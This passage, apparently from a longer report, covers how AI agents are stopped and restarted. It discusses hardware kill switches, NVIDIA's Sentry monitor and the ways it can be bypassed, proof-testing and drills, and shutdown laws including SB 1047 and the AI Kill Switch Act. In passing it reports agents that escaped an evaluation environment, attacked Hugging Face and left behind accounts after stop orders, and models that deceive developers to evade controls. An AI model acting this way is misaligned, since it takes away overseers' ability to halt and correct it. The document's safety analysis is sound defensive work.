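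Licences would last for days so that a network failure doesn't shut down a data centre. That makes the switch far too slow to stop an agent that is emptying a bank account. The blocks also can't detect what the chip is computing, so a dangerous agent on a licensed chip would keep running. Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models or workloads, but leaves open who should decide on authorisation. The proposal is only a design so far. Chips with the blocks would take years to build, and longer to replace the chips now in use, which don't have them.

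NVIDIA, whose chips such a scheme would have to cover, opposes hardware kill switches. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* argues that they "create single points of failure" and cites the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government encryption chip with built-in access for officials, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in selling chips that foreign buyers trust, but its objection is still fair for the authorising keys, even though thousands of separate blocks avoid a single point of failure on the chip itself. NVIDIA accepts optional software features that the user controls, such as remotely wiping a lost phone.

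### NVIDIA's Sentry

In September 2026 NVIDIA announced Sentry, a hardware safeguard that the agents' operator controls. Sentry enforces the operator's policies from BlueField-4, a processor separate from the one that runs the agent. In NVIDIA's reference design, BlueField-4 sits on the server's only path to the AI model (NVIDIA, 2026). Sentry can therefore inspect what passes between the agent and the model, and cut the connection, even if an intruder has taken over the main processor and its operating system. It also checks the memory of the agent's environment for signs of interference, so it doesn't depend on the agent's own reports.

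This greatly strengthens the separation between the agent and its controls, because an agent that escaped from OpenShell's sandbox would still need Sentry's permission to reach its model. According to Infosecurity Magazine, NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* found few details of how this works.

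The speed helps only if Sentry recognises the problem. Hardwareluxx's German report *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA") points out that the result depends on how the operator configures the policies and whether the monitoring recognises harmful behaviour. A payment to a fraudster whose account is in the supplier register might not break any policy. An insider who can edit the policies could also permit what Sentry would otherwise block.

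Sentry also works only on supported hardware, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), and HotHardware reports that only NVIDIA's own servers have it so far. Sentry could not control sub-agents on other machines. A company that buys its processors, agent software and watchdog from NVIDIA also depends on one supplier for all three.

### Which guarantees are provable

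Several of these defences give guarantees that don't depend on how the agent behaves, provided that the builder has implemented them correctly.

| Guarantee | Against whom | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway passes on no call after the lease expires | The agent and anyone who has hijacked it | Calls already passed on, routes around the gateway, and anyone who controls the gateway or its clock |
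| Only a holder of the private key can sign a valid stop order or licence | Anyone without the key | Theft of the key, or a break in the signature method |
| An agent's permissions stay inside a set boundary | The agent and anyone who has hijacked it | Permissions missing from the analysis, and harm done inside the boundary |
| Nobody can secretly alter an old log entry | Anyone who can't also change the separately stored fingerprint | Entries that were false from the start |

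OpenShell's policy prover uses formal logic to check permissions. It either proves that the permissions it has modelled stay within the operator's boundary or finds a specific action that goes beyond it. For the invoice agent, it might prove that no permitted request can reach the payroll database, but it couldn't prove that an invoice is genuine.

A licence for one of Petrie's chips can be reused only if a block happens to repeat a random number, so the protection against reuse is probabilistic. With a million chips, a thousand blocks in each and two licences a day for five years, the chance that a new number matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁶.

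Petrie also describes a backup block that needs no cryptography, in case someone breaks the signature method. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each monthly licence reveals 50 of them. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know up to half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in the next licence. That would take roughly 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one per second, though this guarantee weakens as the chip ages.

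Every proof also depends on some components being trustworthy. In Podala Narasimha's design, these are the cluster's control system, each server's operating system kernel, the gateway, the policy software and the identity verification service. If an intruder takes over one of them, the guarantees that rely on it no longer hold.

No design can guarantee that a stop order arrives when an attacker controls every route to the agent. A lease still limits how long the agent can run, as long as the attacker can't renew it. The company's only protection against the people who run the gateway and hold the keys is to divide their powers so that no one person can disable the stop. That protection fails if enough of them work together.

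## Testing the stop, using it in time and restarting

A lease or a signature check can be well designed and still fail in use because somebody set a clock wrong or forgot to route one tool through the gateway. The company therefore has to test the stop as installed. Four measures describe how well it works.

| Measure | What it counts | Where to find it for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping time | Time from the command to the last new action that an outside service accepts | The bank's and the mail server's records |
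| Remaining activity | Programs, credentials, scheduled runs and pending transfers that are still live afterwards | Both servers, the scheduler, the gateway and the bank |
| Spurious trips | Automatic halts of proper runs, per thousand runs | A clerk's verdict on each halt |
| Failure on demand | The chance that the stop doesn't work when somebody uses it | Regular tests and the calculation below |

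An average stopping time can mislead, so the company should also record the slowest. If nineteen tests take three seconds each and the twentieth takes fourteen minutes, the average is 45 seconds, which is not close to any of the actual times. The company should also check again for remaining activity later in the day. A stop at 10 a.m. can seem complete at 10:05 and fail at 6 p.m., when the scheduler starts the next run. In July, an administrator account that OpenAI's agents had created still existed more than seven hours after the first stop orders.

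The breaker that halted about 100 out of 10,000 runs that were working properly has a rate of 10 spurious trips per thousand. A breaker that never trips would score zero, so staff also need to plant known faults and check that it reacts. Small samples prove little, since the true rate could still be up to 3 per thousand after a first thousand runs without a spurious trip.

### The chance of failure on demand

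A kill switch can be broken for months without anyone noticing, because the fault has no effect until somebody presses the switch. Chemical plants have the same problem with their automatic shutdown systems. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, distinguishes faults that cause needless shutdowns from hidden faults that may keep the system from acting. The chance that a hidden fault has appeared grows with the time since the last test.

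If hidden faults arrive at a rate of *λ* per year and the company tests every *T* years, it can expect *λT* faults between tests. Each one is equally likely to start at any point in the interval, so it stays hidden for *T/2* on average. The switch is therefore out of action for this share of the time:

*chance of failure on demand ≈ λ × T ÷ 2*.

A switch that fails silently once in five years has a *λ* of 0.2. If the company tests it yearly, the chance that it doesn't work when needed is 0.2 × 1 ÷ 2 = 10%. Monthly tests cut this to about 0.8%, and weekly tests to 0.2%.

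The approximation holds only when emergencies are rare and repairs are quick. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* limits it to systems that face at most one emergency a year, and at most two per test. If the finance manager needs the switch every week, an emergency will usually expose a hidden fault before a monthly test does. The company can then expect about one failed stop every five years, and monthly tests barely reduce that rate.

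Another assumption is that each test finds every fault. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, add the assumptions that the test matches the conditions of a real emergency and introduces no new faults. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough. HSE's example is a valve that the plant can test fully only every four years, which gives it a 3.2% chance of failure. Adding a partial test every three months, which finds just over half of the faults, lowers that to 1.5%. Running the partial test every hour would still leave 1.4%, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from faults it can't find.

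The invoice agent's switch could have the same weakness. Suppose a monthly test presses the button and checks that the gateway refuses a dummy call, which would reveal three quarters of the faults. The rest concern the bank, and only a yearly drill checks whether it really rejects the revoked credential. The chance of failure is then

*0.15 × (1/12) ÷ 2 + 0.05 × 1 ÷ 2 ≈ 3.1%*,

almost four times what the company would calculate if it assumed that the monthly test found everything. Operations Engineer's *Testing of safety systems* therefore asks for a demonstration that the whole chain works from end to end. The flaw in Microsoft's test system that let two agents each spend the full $2 cap had passed every test.

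The rate of one fault in five years is an assumption, and a new switch has no record to check it against. Thirty monthly tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the average chance of failure is below about 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 150 tests without a failure. Fifty agents with separate copies of the same switch, each tested monthly, would provide that many tests in three months. Software faults also tend to follow changes rather than occur at a steady rate, so staff should test after every change to the agent's tools, credentials or gateway, even if the next monthly test isn't due.

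### Drills on a live system

The most convincing test stops a real agent during real work, but it doesn't require a real emergency. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, point out that deliberately upsetting a running plant is often infeasible or even dangerous. Staff can test the invoice agent's breaker without hijacking the agent by having it pay one cent each to five accounts that the company owns but has never paid before.

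Before a kill switch drill, staff pay anything urgent and choose a quiet hour. One person presses the switch while another watches the bank's record and notes the last transfer it accepts. They then search both servers for leftover programs, try the revoked credential from a different machine, and wait until after 6 p.m. to see whether the evening run starts. The drill ends when the agent is working again, because the restart can fail too.

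Such a drill can leave payments half done, or stop other agents that turn out to share the credential. Somebody may forget to reconnect the switch afterwards, so that it fails the next time it is needed. Staff may also mistake a real alarm for part of the exercise. The company can limit these risks by rehearsing first on a copy of the system with a fake bank, then stopping one sub-agent, and finally the whole system. A clerk should be ready to pay invoices by hand, and everyone should know a phrase that means "this is not a drill". Afterwards, a second person should confirm that the switch is live.

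The bank and the cloud provider should take part in the drill, since the company can't test their share of the stop alone. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues list questions for anyone ordering a stop, including who owns the mechanism and how to contact them. The company can test the contact details during a drill by calling the bank's emergency number at 3 a.m.

How often to drill depends on what is at stake. If a drill costs *C*, the company needs the switch *D* times a year and a failed stop costs *L*, the yearly cost is *C/T + D × L × λT/2*. It is lowest when

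*T = √(2C / (λDL))*.

If a drill costs $200, there is one emergency a year and a failed stop loses $40,000, the best interval between drills is about twelve weeks, at a yearly cost of about $1,800. Drilling once a year would raise the yearly cost to $4,200, and drilling once a month would raise it to $2,700. If a failed stop could cost $10 million, the best interval would be about five days, and the company would need to automate most of the test.

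### When nobody presses

These figures apply only if somebody presses the switch. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the machinery. Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026) reports that more than a dozen people passed in the next 22 minutes. Two briefly tried to help, but nobody pressed the emergency stop button. An employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

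The two who tried to help were evidently willing to act, so they may not have known about the button or thought of it. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing and she suffered a hand injury, but this time, Perez notes, it stopped within about two minutes. Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports that a fellow rider had pressed the button and that the authority praised the action. One rescue can't show that the campaign worked, but the advice takes little effort to follow. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) tells riders to note where the buttons are as they approach.

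Publicizing a stop control can also invite misuse. Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicize its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. Pranks are less likely in an office than in a station, so a company can safely put the stop control on the same screen as the alarm.

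Pilots know how to abandon a landing but rarely do it when the rules require it. An approach is unstable if readings such as speed or rate of descent are outside the airline's limits below a set height. The crew should then break off the landing and climb away, which is called a go-around. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and around 3% of those end in a go-around.

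*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) surveyed 2,340 pilots and 128 airline managers to find the reasons. Pilots did not find the limits realistic. Managers, on average, thought compliance across the industry was six times as high as it was, although few of those invited took part. Pilots also reported a potentially hazardous outcome in one go-around out of ten, so some of the 388 crews who landed anyway may have chosen well. Blajev and Curtis propose new criteria partly because the old ones may require go-arounds when the risk is very low. But a couple of airlines reported compliance close to 100%, so pilots will follow such a rule under some conditions.

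Slow or missing human responses can easily cause more failures than the switch itself. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits a basic alarm that relies on an operator with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten, which assumes that the response fails at least one time in ten. If the operator fails one time in ten and the switch fails 0.8% of the time, the total chance of failure is 10.7%. Testing the switch weekly instead of monthly would only lower this to 10.2%. Unannounced drills, timed from the alarm rather than the command, would show how large the human share of failures is at a particular company.

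### Who may press, and on what evidence

The person who first sees a problem often has no authority to stop it. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. For the invoice agent, the company could go further and let any clerk hold new transfers for half an hour, because a hold does little harm and is easy to reverse. One of the named managers would then decide whether to halt the agent.

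The evidence required to stop an agent should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If a needless stop costs $40 and a missed one costs $40,000, stopping is worthwhile once the chance of real trouble exceeds 40 ÷ 40,000, or 0.1%. A single phone call from a supplier about a strange invoice would be reason enough. An agent that controls an insulin pump needs a higher threshold unless a nurse is at the bedside, because a needless stop could harm the patient. Staff shouldn't have to work out the threshold during an incident, so the company should write down the triggers beforehand, for example "a supplier disputes a change of bank details, and nobody can explain it within five minutes".

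Blajev and Curtis think automatic alerts could be the most effective way to improve pilots' decisions. An alert to the finance manager should likewise recommend a stop in plain words and give the reason, instead of showing a graph that the manager has to interpret. If nobody answers within a set time, the orchestrator can begin a controlled stop itself, provided the agent has a safe state to stop in.

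Anyone who stops the agent in good faith should face no penalty, even if the alarm was false. Managers who complain about every lost hour will teach staff to wait for certainty. Deliberate misuse is different, and London's railway byelaws allow a fine for setting off an emergency system without reasonable cause. Blajev and Curtis also recommend that airlines follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. The equivalent for agents is to review every alarm after which nobody stopped the agent, such as the one on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. A company that reviews only the stops will learn about its false alarms but not about the times when staff should have stopped an agent and didn't.

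### Why an agent should not reset itself

Fowler's timed reset suits a server that recovers by itself, where a failed trial call produces only one more error message. A hijacked agent doesn't recover by waiting, so a failed trial can send another payment to a thief. An intruder who knows the interval can also wait for it to pass.

Suppose a fraudster collects $500 per transfer and the invoice agent's breaker trips after five payments to new accounts. If a person has to reset it, the loss stops at $2,500. If it resets itself every hour, the agent can pay another $2,500 each time, until the $40,000 transfer budget ends the run after about fifteen hours. Automatic reset is still reasonable when the breaker tripped only because the model's provider was down, so the breaker should record which signal tripped it.

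### Restarting in order

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company frameworks for AI and found none that fully explains what to preserve after a stop or when operation may resume. A company running agents therefore has to write that procedure itself, ideally before a stop happens. Industrial regulators treat restarting separately from shutdown. For example, HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)*, a guide for inspectors of offshore installations, has an appendix on putting plant back into service.

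Staff preserve the evidence before restarting the programs, because a restart may overwrite it. They copy the conversation, the gateway's log, the agent's memory and its settings to a place the agent can't reach, and note which version of the model was running. Microsoft's TokenOps records the step and the policy that ended a run, and the calls that led up to it. This record shows why the breaker tripped but not necessarily what went wrong. For example, five new accounts in an hour could be the result of fraud or a bank merger.

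While someone looks for the cause, others can close the tasks that the halt left open. They ask the bank which transfers it received, then mark those invoices as paid, along with any that a clerk has paid by hand since the halt. They also delete queued messages and cancel approvals that managers gave before the halt, since the reasons for them may no longer hold. If nobody can find the cause, the company can keep paying by hand or restart the agent with fewer permissions, because the fault could return if the agent restarted unchanged.

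The agent then comes back in stages, as Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. It might first only read and file invoices, then prepare transfers that a clerk approves one by one, then pay known suppliers up to a low limit, and finally resume its full work. The length of each stage depends on how often the fault appeared. If it affected one payment in twenty, ten good payments prove little, because an unrepaired agent would produce ten in a row 60% of the time. It would produce sixty in a row, about a day's work, only 5% of the time. If an intruder is waiting for the clerk to stop checking, no number of good payments gives the same assurance, so the company needs to find and close the way in.

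Two people should sign off on the restart. One is the finance manager, who knows what the delay is costing but will feel pressure from unpaid suppliers. The other should therefore be someone from security who isn't responsible for those payments. They record the cause, what has changed and what would make them stop the agent again. Before they sign, someone presses the kill switch again to test it, because the restarted agent has a new bank credential and a switch set up to revoke the old one would leave the new one working.

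## The full-shutdown requirement in California's SB 1047

A company that runs an agent decides what kind of stop to build and when to use it. SB 1047 would have taken part of that choice away from the developers of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and the California legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

### What developers would have had to do

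The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a full shutdown as ending the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered model and all "covered model derivatives" that the developer controls. Derivatives include exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned (trained further) on new data. Closing a model to customers would not have been a full shutdown if the developer's own researchers were still using it.

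Until 2027, the bill covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency could change the numbers of operations from 2027, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation. At a price of $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, a training run reaches both main thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. If the price halved, a model would need twice as many operations to be covered. A June 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, acknowledged that the legislature might have to revise the dollar threshold if cheaper models proved dangerous.

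SB 1047 would have required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. The bill did not define "promptly", so a court would have had to decide whether a delay like OpenAI's ten days in July 2026 was acceptable. The bill also didn't require drills or specify how to build the switch, though from 2026 an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance annually.

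The bill also required developers to describe in detail, in a written safety protocol, the conditions under which they would carry out a full shutdown. It set no minimum conditions, but the protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check, and the developer had to follow it as written. For example, a developer that had promised to shut a model down if its weights were stolen would arguably have broken the law by keeping it running after a theft. The public might never have learned of the promise, because developers could redact the published protocol to protect public safety or trade secrets, but the attorney general could ask for the full text.

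The bill required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This was its only provision about the harm a shutdown can do. The bill did not require a wind-down, a warning to customers or a backup. A developer also can't weigh the effect on a water utility if it doesn't know the utility uses its model, perhaps through another firm's product.

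### What cluster operators would have had to do

The bill put a separate duty on operators of computing clusters, which it defined as sets of machines with fast network links and a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster with the minimum capacity, running at full speed, would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down any resources that were training or running models under the customer's control.

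The operator's switch would have worked even if the developer had refused to act or lost control of its own systems. It was also less selective than the developer's, because it could have stopped all of a customer's models at once. The bill didn't specify when operators should use the switch or require them to consider critical infrastructure. An earlier version mentioned emergencies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). A firm running a finished model on a few servers would not have used enough computing power to trigger the duty.

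### How released weights dropped out

The Senate Judiciary Committee described the original requirement as a "kill switch" for a model and all its copies and derivatives. Developers were exempt if they could rule out dangerous capabilities. In June, the Assembly committee removed that exemption, so the requirement applied to every covered model, but it also narrowed what a shutdown had to cover.

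| Version | What a full shutdown had to stop | Openly released copies |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the June amendments | The model, its copies and its derivatives on any machine held by the developer or a cluster operator | Included on large clusters, unless a licence exception applied |
| Assembly committee's June text | Any of: training, "a covered model", and derivatives the developer controls | Probably excluded, though "a covered model" had no such limit |
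| Bill as passed in August | All of: training, a covered model the developer controls, and derivatives the developer controls | Excluded once outside the developer's control |

The oldest of these texts apparently required a developer to be able to stop a released copy of its model even if a stranger was running it on a rented cluster. Supporters of open models objected that only the developer of a closed model could do this. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that an amendment then exempted models under certain licences. In practice, these were standard licences open to anyone without negotiation. The California Chamber of Commerce still found the exception hard to interpret and too weak.

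The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the exception with a simpler test of whether the developer controls the model. It assured open-source developers that the models they download "will not contain an immutable kill switch", since the original developer could build the shutdown into its own hardware instead. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* likewise says that, under the final text, a developer need not be able to shut down other people's copies of released weights, because those copies are outside its control.

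The change made the duty possible to meet, but it excluded the copies that are hardest to stop. Publishing a model's weights would have reduced what its developer had to be able to shut down. The developer would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives, including those it didn't control, from causing catastrophic harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. A court would probably have counted the inability to recall a model as part of that risk.

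### Three cases

If the invoice agent had run on a covered model and started paying a fraudster, the company using the agent would have had no shutdown duty under the bill. A full shutdown by the developer would have saved at most $40,000 and cut off every other customer. The bill didn't require developers to be able to close one customer's account or halt a single run.

The bill targeted much larger harms, such as mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. An agent could in principle cause that much harm in one run, but even then the bill would have required only a way to stop the model, not the individual run. A less prominent requirement, that developers take reasonable care to make a model's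 actions traceable to that model, might have helped more with agents. In July 2026, Hugging Face could not tell whose model was attacking it.

Whether a developer would have to be able to shut down a fine-tuned copy on another firm's servers depends on who controls the copy. If the developer rented the servers, it would need that ability. If the firm downloaded published weights and spent $50,000 on fine-tuning, neither would have a shutdown duty. If the firm's fine-tuning passed both thresholds, the firm would have created a new covered model and would need its own shutdown capability. Because the bill did not define "controlled", it is less clear whether the developer would have a duty if a negotiated contract let it demand the copy's deletion but gave it no technical access.

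The definition of a derivative also appears to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it covers a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so the shutdown requirement might not apply to a copy fine-tuned for less on the developer's own servers. In the supporters' summary, any modified version is a derivative. The bill also required courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, so a judge would probably have disregarded the error.

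For a model still in training, the bill required the developer to have the ability from the first day to stop the training, and the operator of a rented cluster had to have a switch too. Neither had to delete the weights, and the bill set no conditions for restarting, so the developer could resume from a saved copy. A full shutdown covered only models, not accounts that agents had created.

### Who could have ordered a shutdown

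Under SB 1047, the attorney general could sue a developer, and a court could then grant an injunction or "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". No official could order a halt on their own authority. Earlier versions had expressly listed court orders for a full shutdown and for deletion of a model's weights. Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the August amendments stopped naming those remedies. Calvin adds that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

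A judge could probably still have ordered a developer to stop operating a model, but only after the attorney general filed a case and persuaded the court. The written protocol was therefore the bill's main route to a quick shutdown, and it relied on the developer to act.

The fines were also unlikely to reveal a faulty switch before an emergency. A court could fine a developer only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage, theft or an imminent threat to public safety. Until then, a developer with no working switch would have faced no fine, though the auditor might have reported the problem. For a first violation, the maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations it was 30%. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

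Earlier drafts would also have created a Frontier Model Division to issue guidance on AI emergencies and on what the governor could order after proclaiming one. The August amendments removed both the division and the guidance. The bill would have left the governor's existing emergency powers unchanged.

### Objections and replies

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the bill's opponents, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support.

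Much of the dispute over shutdown concerned open models. The Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would have to build shutdown into their models and could be liable for uses they couldn't control. The test of control answered the objection about shutdown, but Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* objected that the duty to prevent dangerous modifications would still make large open models hard to develop or use. Calvin replied that the August amendments required only reasonable care and held developers responsible only for harms their models caused or materially enabled. Firms that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have had no duties as developers. These changes only partly answered the objection, because a developer deciding whether to publish weights would still have had to predict what strangers might do with them.

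Opponents also argued that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger. A coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a small malicious model could be riskier than a large responsible one. Wiener replied that average performance rises predictably with computing power, so a model larger than any before it deserves testing. That is a good reason to test large models for dangerous knowledge, but it is less convincing for agents, because a small model with access to a bank account can do more immediate damage than a larger one that can only answer questions.

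Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dismissed the bill's scenarios as "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The committee pointed out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement warning of a risk of extinction from AI. OpenAI's shutdown of its research model in July 2026 was a real case in which a developer needed to find and stop every copy, though the harm was far less severe than the statement warned of.

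In *Regulating the Future* (2024), the law firm Gibson Dunn notes that the bill did not require a developer or its model to have any connection with California, which left it open to a constitutional challenge. The firm also thought that the compulsory risk assessments might violate free-speech protections. But it expected most of the bill to survive, including the duties to take technical steps, which would cover the shutdown capability.

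### The veto and SB 53

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not mention shutdown and objected mainly that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to even basic functions of a large system. Newsom thought any such law had to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, but agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting and accepted that the state might have to act alone.

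These reasons apply only partly to the shutdown duty. Newsom was right that where an agent is used matters, since halting an insulin pump's controller is very different from halting an invoice agent. But a developer that hosts a model for millions of customers needs a way to shut it down, however those customers use it. Extending the duty to smaller models would have helped where developers host them, but not where the weights are already public.

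SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed in 2025, dropped the duty to have a shutdown capability, though a developer may still describe a kill switch in its published safety plans. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It sets no particular standards for those explanations. Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047.

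## Other shutdown laws and bills to late 2026

SB 53 doesn't let any official halt a model, and neither does New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. Perez notes that both laws require developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, but give nobody the authority to interrupt that model.

Newer proposals would go further. In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to pass an AI Emergency Button Act in September, and California published a plan for state shutdown orders in November. The European Union and South Korea have passed laws that mention stopping an AI system. Kennedy's bill would leave the shutdown decision to companies. The others compare as follows.

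| | What must be stoppable | Who may order a halt | Trigger | Review | Care for people who depend on the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Large commercial AI systems | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court; a petition to the Secretary doesn't suspend the order | Notice to users; officials must consider backups when writing the rules |
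| California's plan (not yet a bill) | Large developers' models | State officials | An imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control | A court, after the order takes effect | The least restrictive measure that works |
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems | Staff of the organisation using the system; no official can press the button | The system presents a risk | None needed for an organisation's own stop | The system must halt "in a safe state" |
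| Korea's informatization law | Nothing; a minister may recommend a shutdown function | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The recipient may refuse for good cause | No provision |

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. It covers a system only if the company also offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The company with the invoice agent would have no duties under the act, but the developer of the agent's model might.

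A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the system from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down.

The power to suspend one account, which had no equivalent in SB 1047, could let a developer cut off a fraudster's agent without affecting other customers. Suspending a pattern of use is harder because the company must first recognise the pattern. Anthropic took more than two weeks to bring back Fable 5 with a classifier for the reported bypass. If the Secretary named a new pattern, a company might be unable to block it the same day without closing the whole service.

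H.R. 9917 doesn't define "shut down". SB 1047 made clear that a full shutdown included the developer's own use and excluded copies outside the developer's control, but H.R. 9917 would leave both questions to the Secretary's rules. The bill only directs the Secretary, in annual updates to the definitions of who and what it covers, to consider how developers make their weights available.

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu states in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that developers would have to be able to throttle a system as well as suspend it or shut it down. But throttling isn't among the four required capabilities. It is on a separate list of measures that the Secretary must consider when writing the rules but doesn't have to require. The list also includes disabling one capability and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the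 system. Officials must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure.

The rules would be due 90 days after enactment, while the department's voluntary standards for shutting a system down would be due after 180 days. Companies might have to build a kill switch before they saw those standards. The bill also doesn't require drills. The department would have to verify compliance after a company had carried out an order, so a fault might go unnoticed until an emergency.

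### From an order to its review

The Secretary would act through the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. If they found that a covered incident had occurred, the Secretary could order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a shutdown.

The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would check compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress. Preserving the weights keeps the evidence and allows a restart, but an intruder could still steal them.

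The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. It could therefore wait a week for the department's first answer, and a full halt of that length would cost a company that earns $20 billion a year from the system about $380 million in revenue. The bill offers no compensation if the order was a mistake. Only the company can request reconsideration or petition the court, so a hospital that had lost its software would have to rely on the company to object.

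Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions, which include the duty to obey an order. The higher fine would strongly deter a company at the $500 million threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. But a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns about $55 million a day, so defying a shutdown order would cost it much less than obeying. The Secretary could still ask the attorney general to sue, and a company that ignored a court order would face far more serious consequences.

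### Whether the July 2026 incident would count

An order requires a covered incident, which the bill defines as any of four events. The first is conduct by a system that its developer or operator didn't intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The second is a system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitor. The third is interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

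Only the damage test has a minimum. If a covered model ran an agent that ignored instructions and emptied somebody's inbox, an official might well call that a loss of control. Companies would have 15 days to report each covered incident they knew of, so a broad reading of "loss of control" could send the department more minor reports than it can handle.

All four definitions exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover an incident that began in such an evaluation.

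There is a good argument that it would, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. Hugging Face had also not agreed to take part in any test. An official could reasonably conclude that, for legal purposes, the evaluation ended when the agents left the controlled environment.

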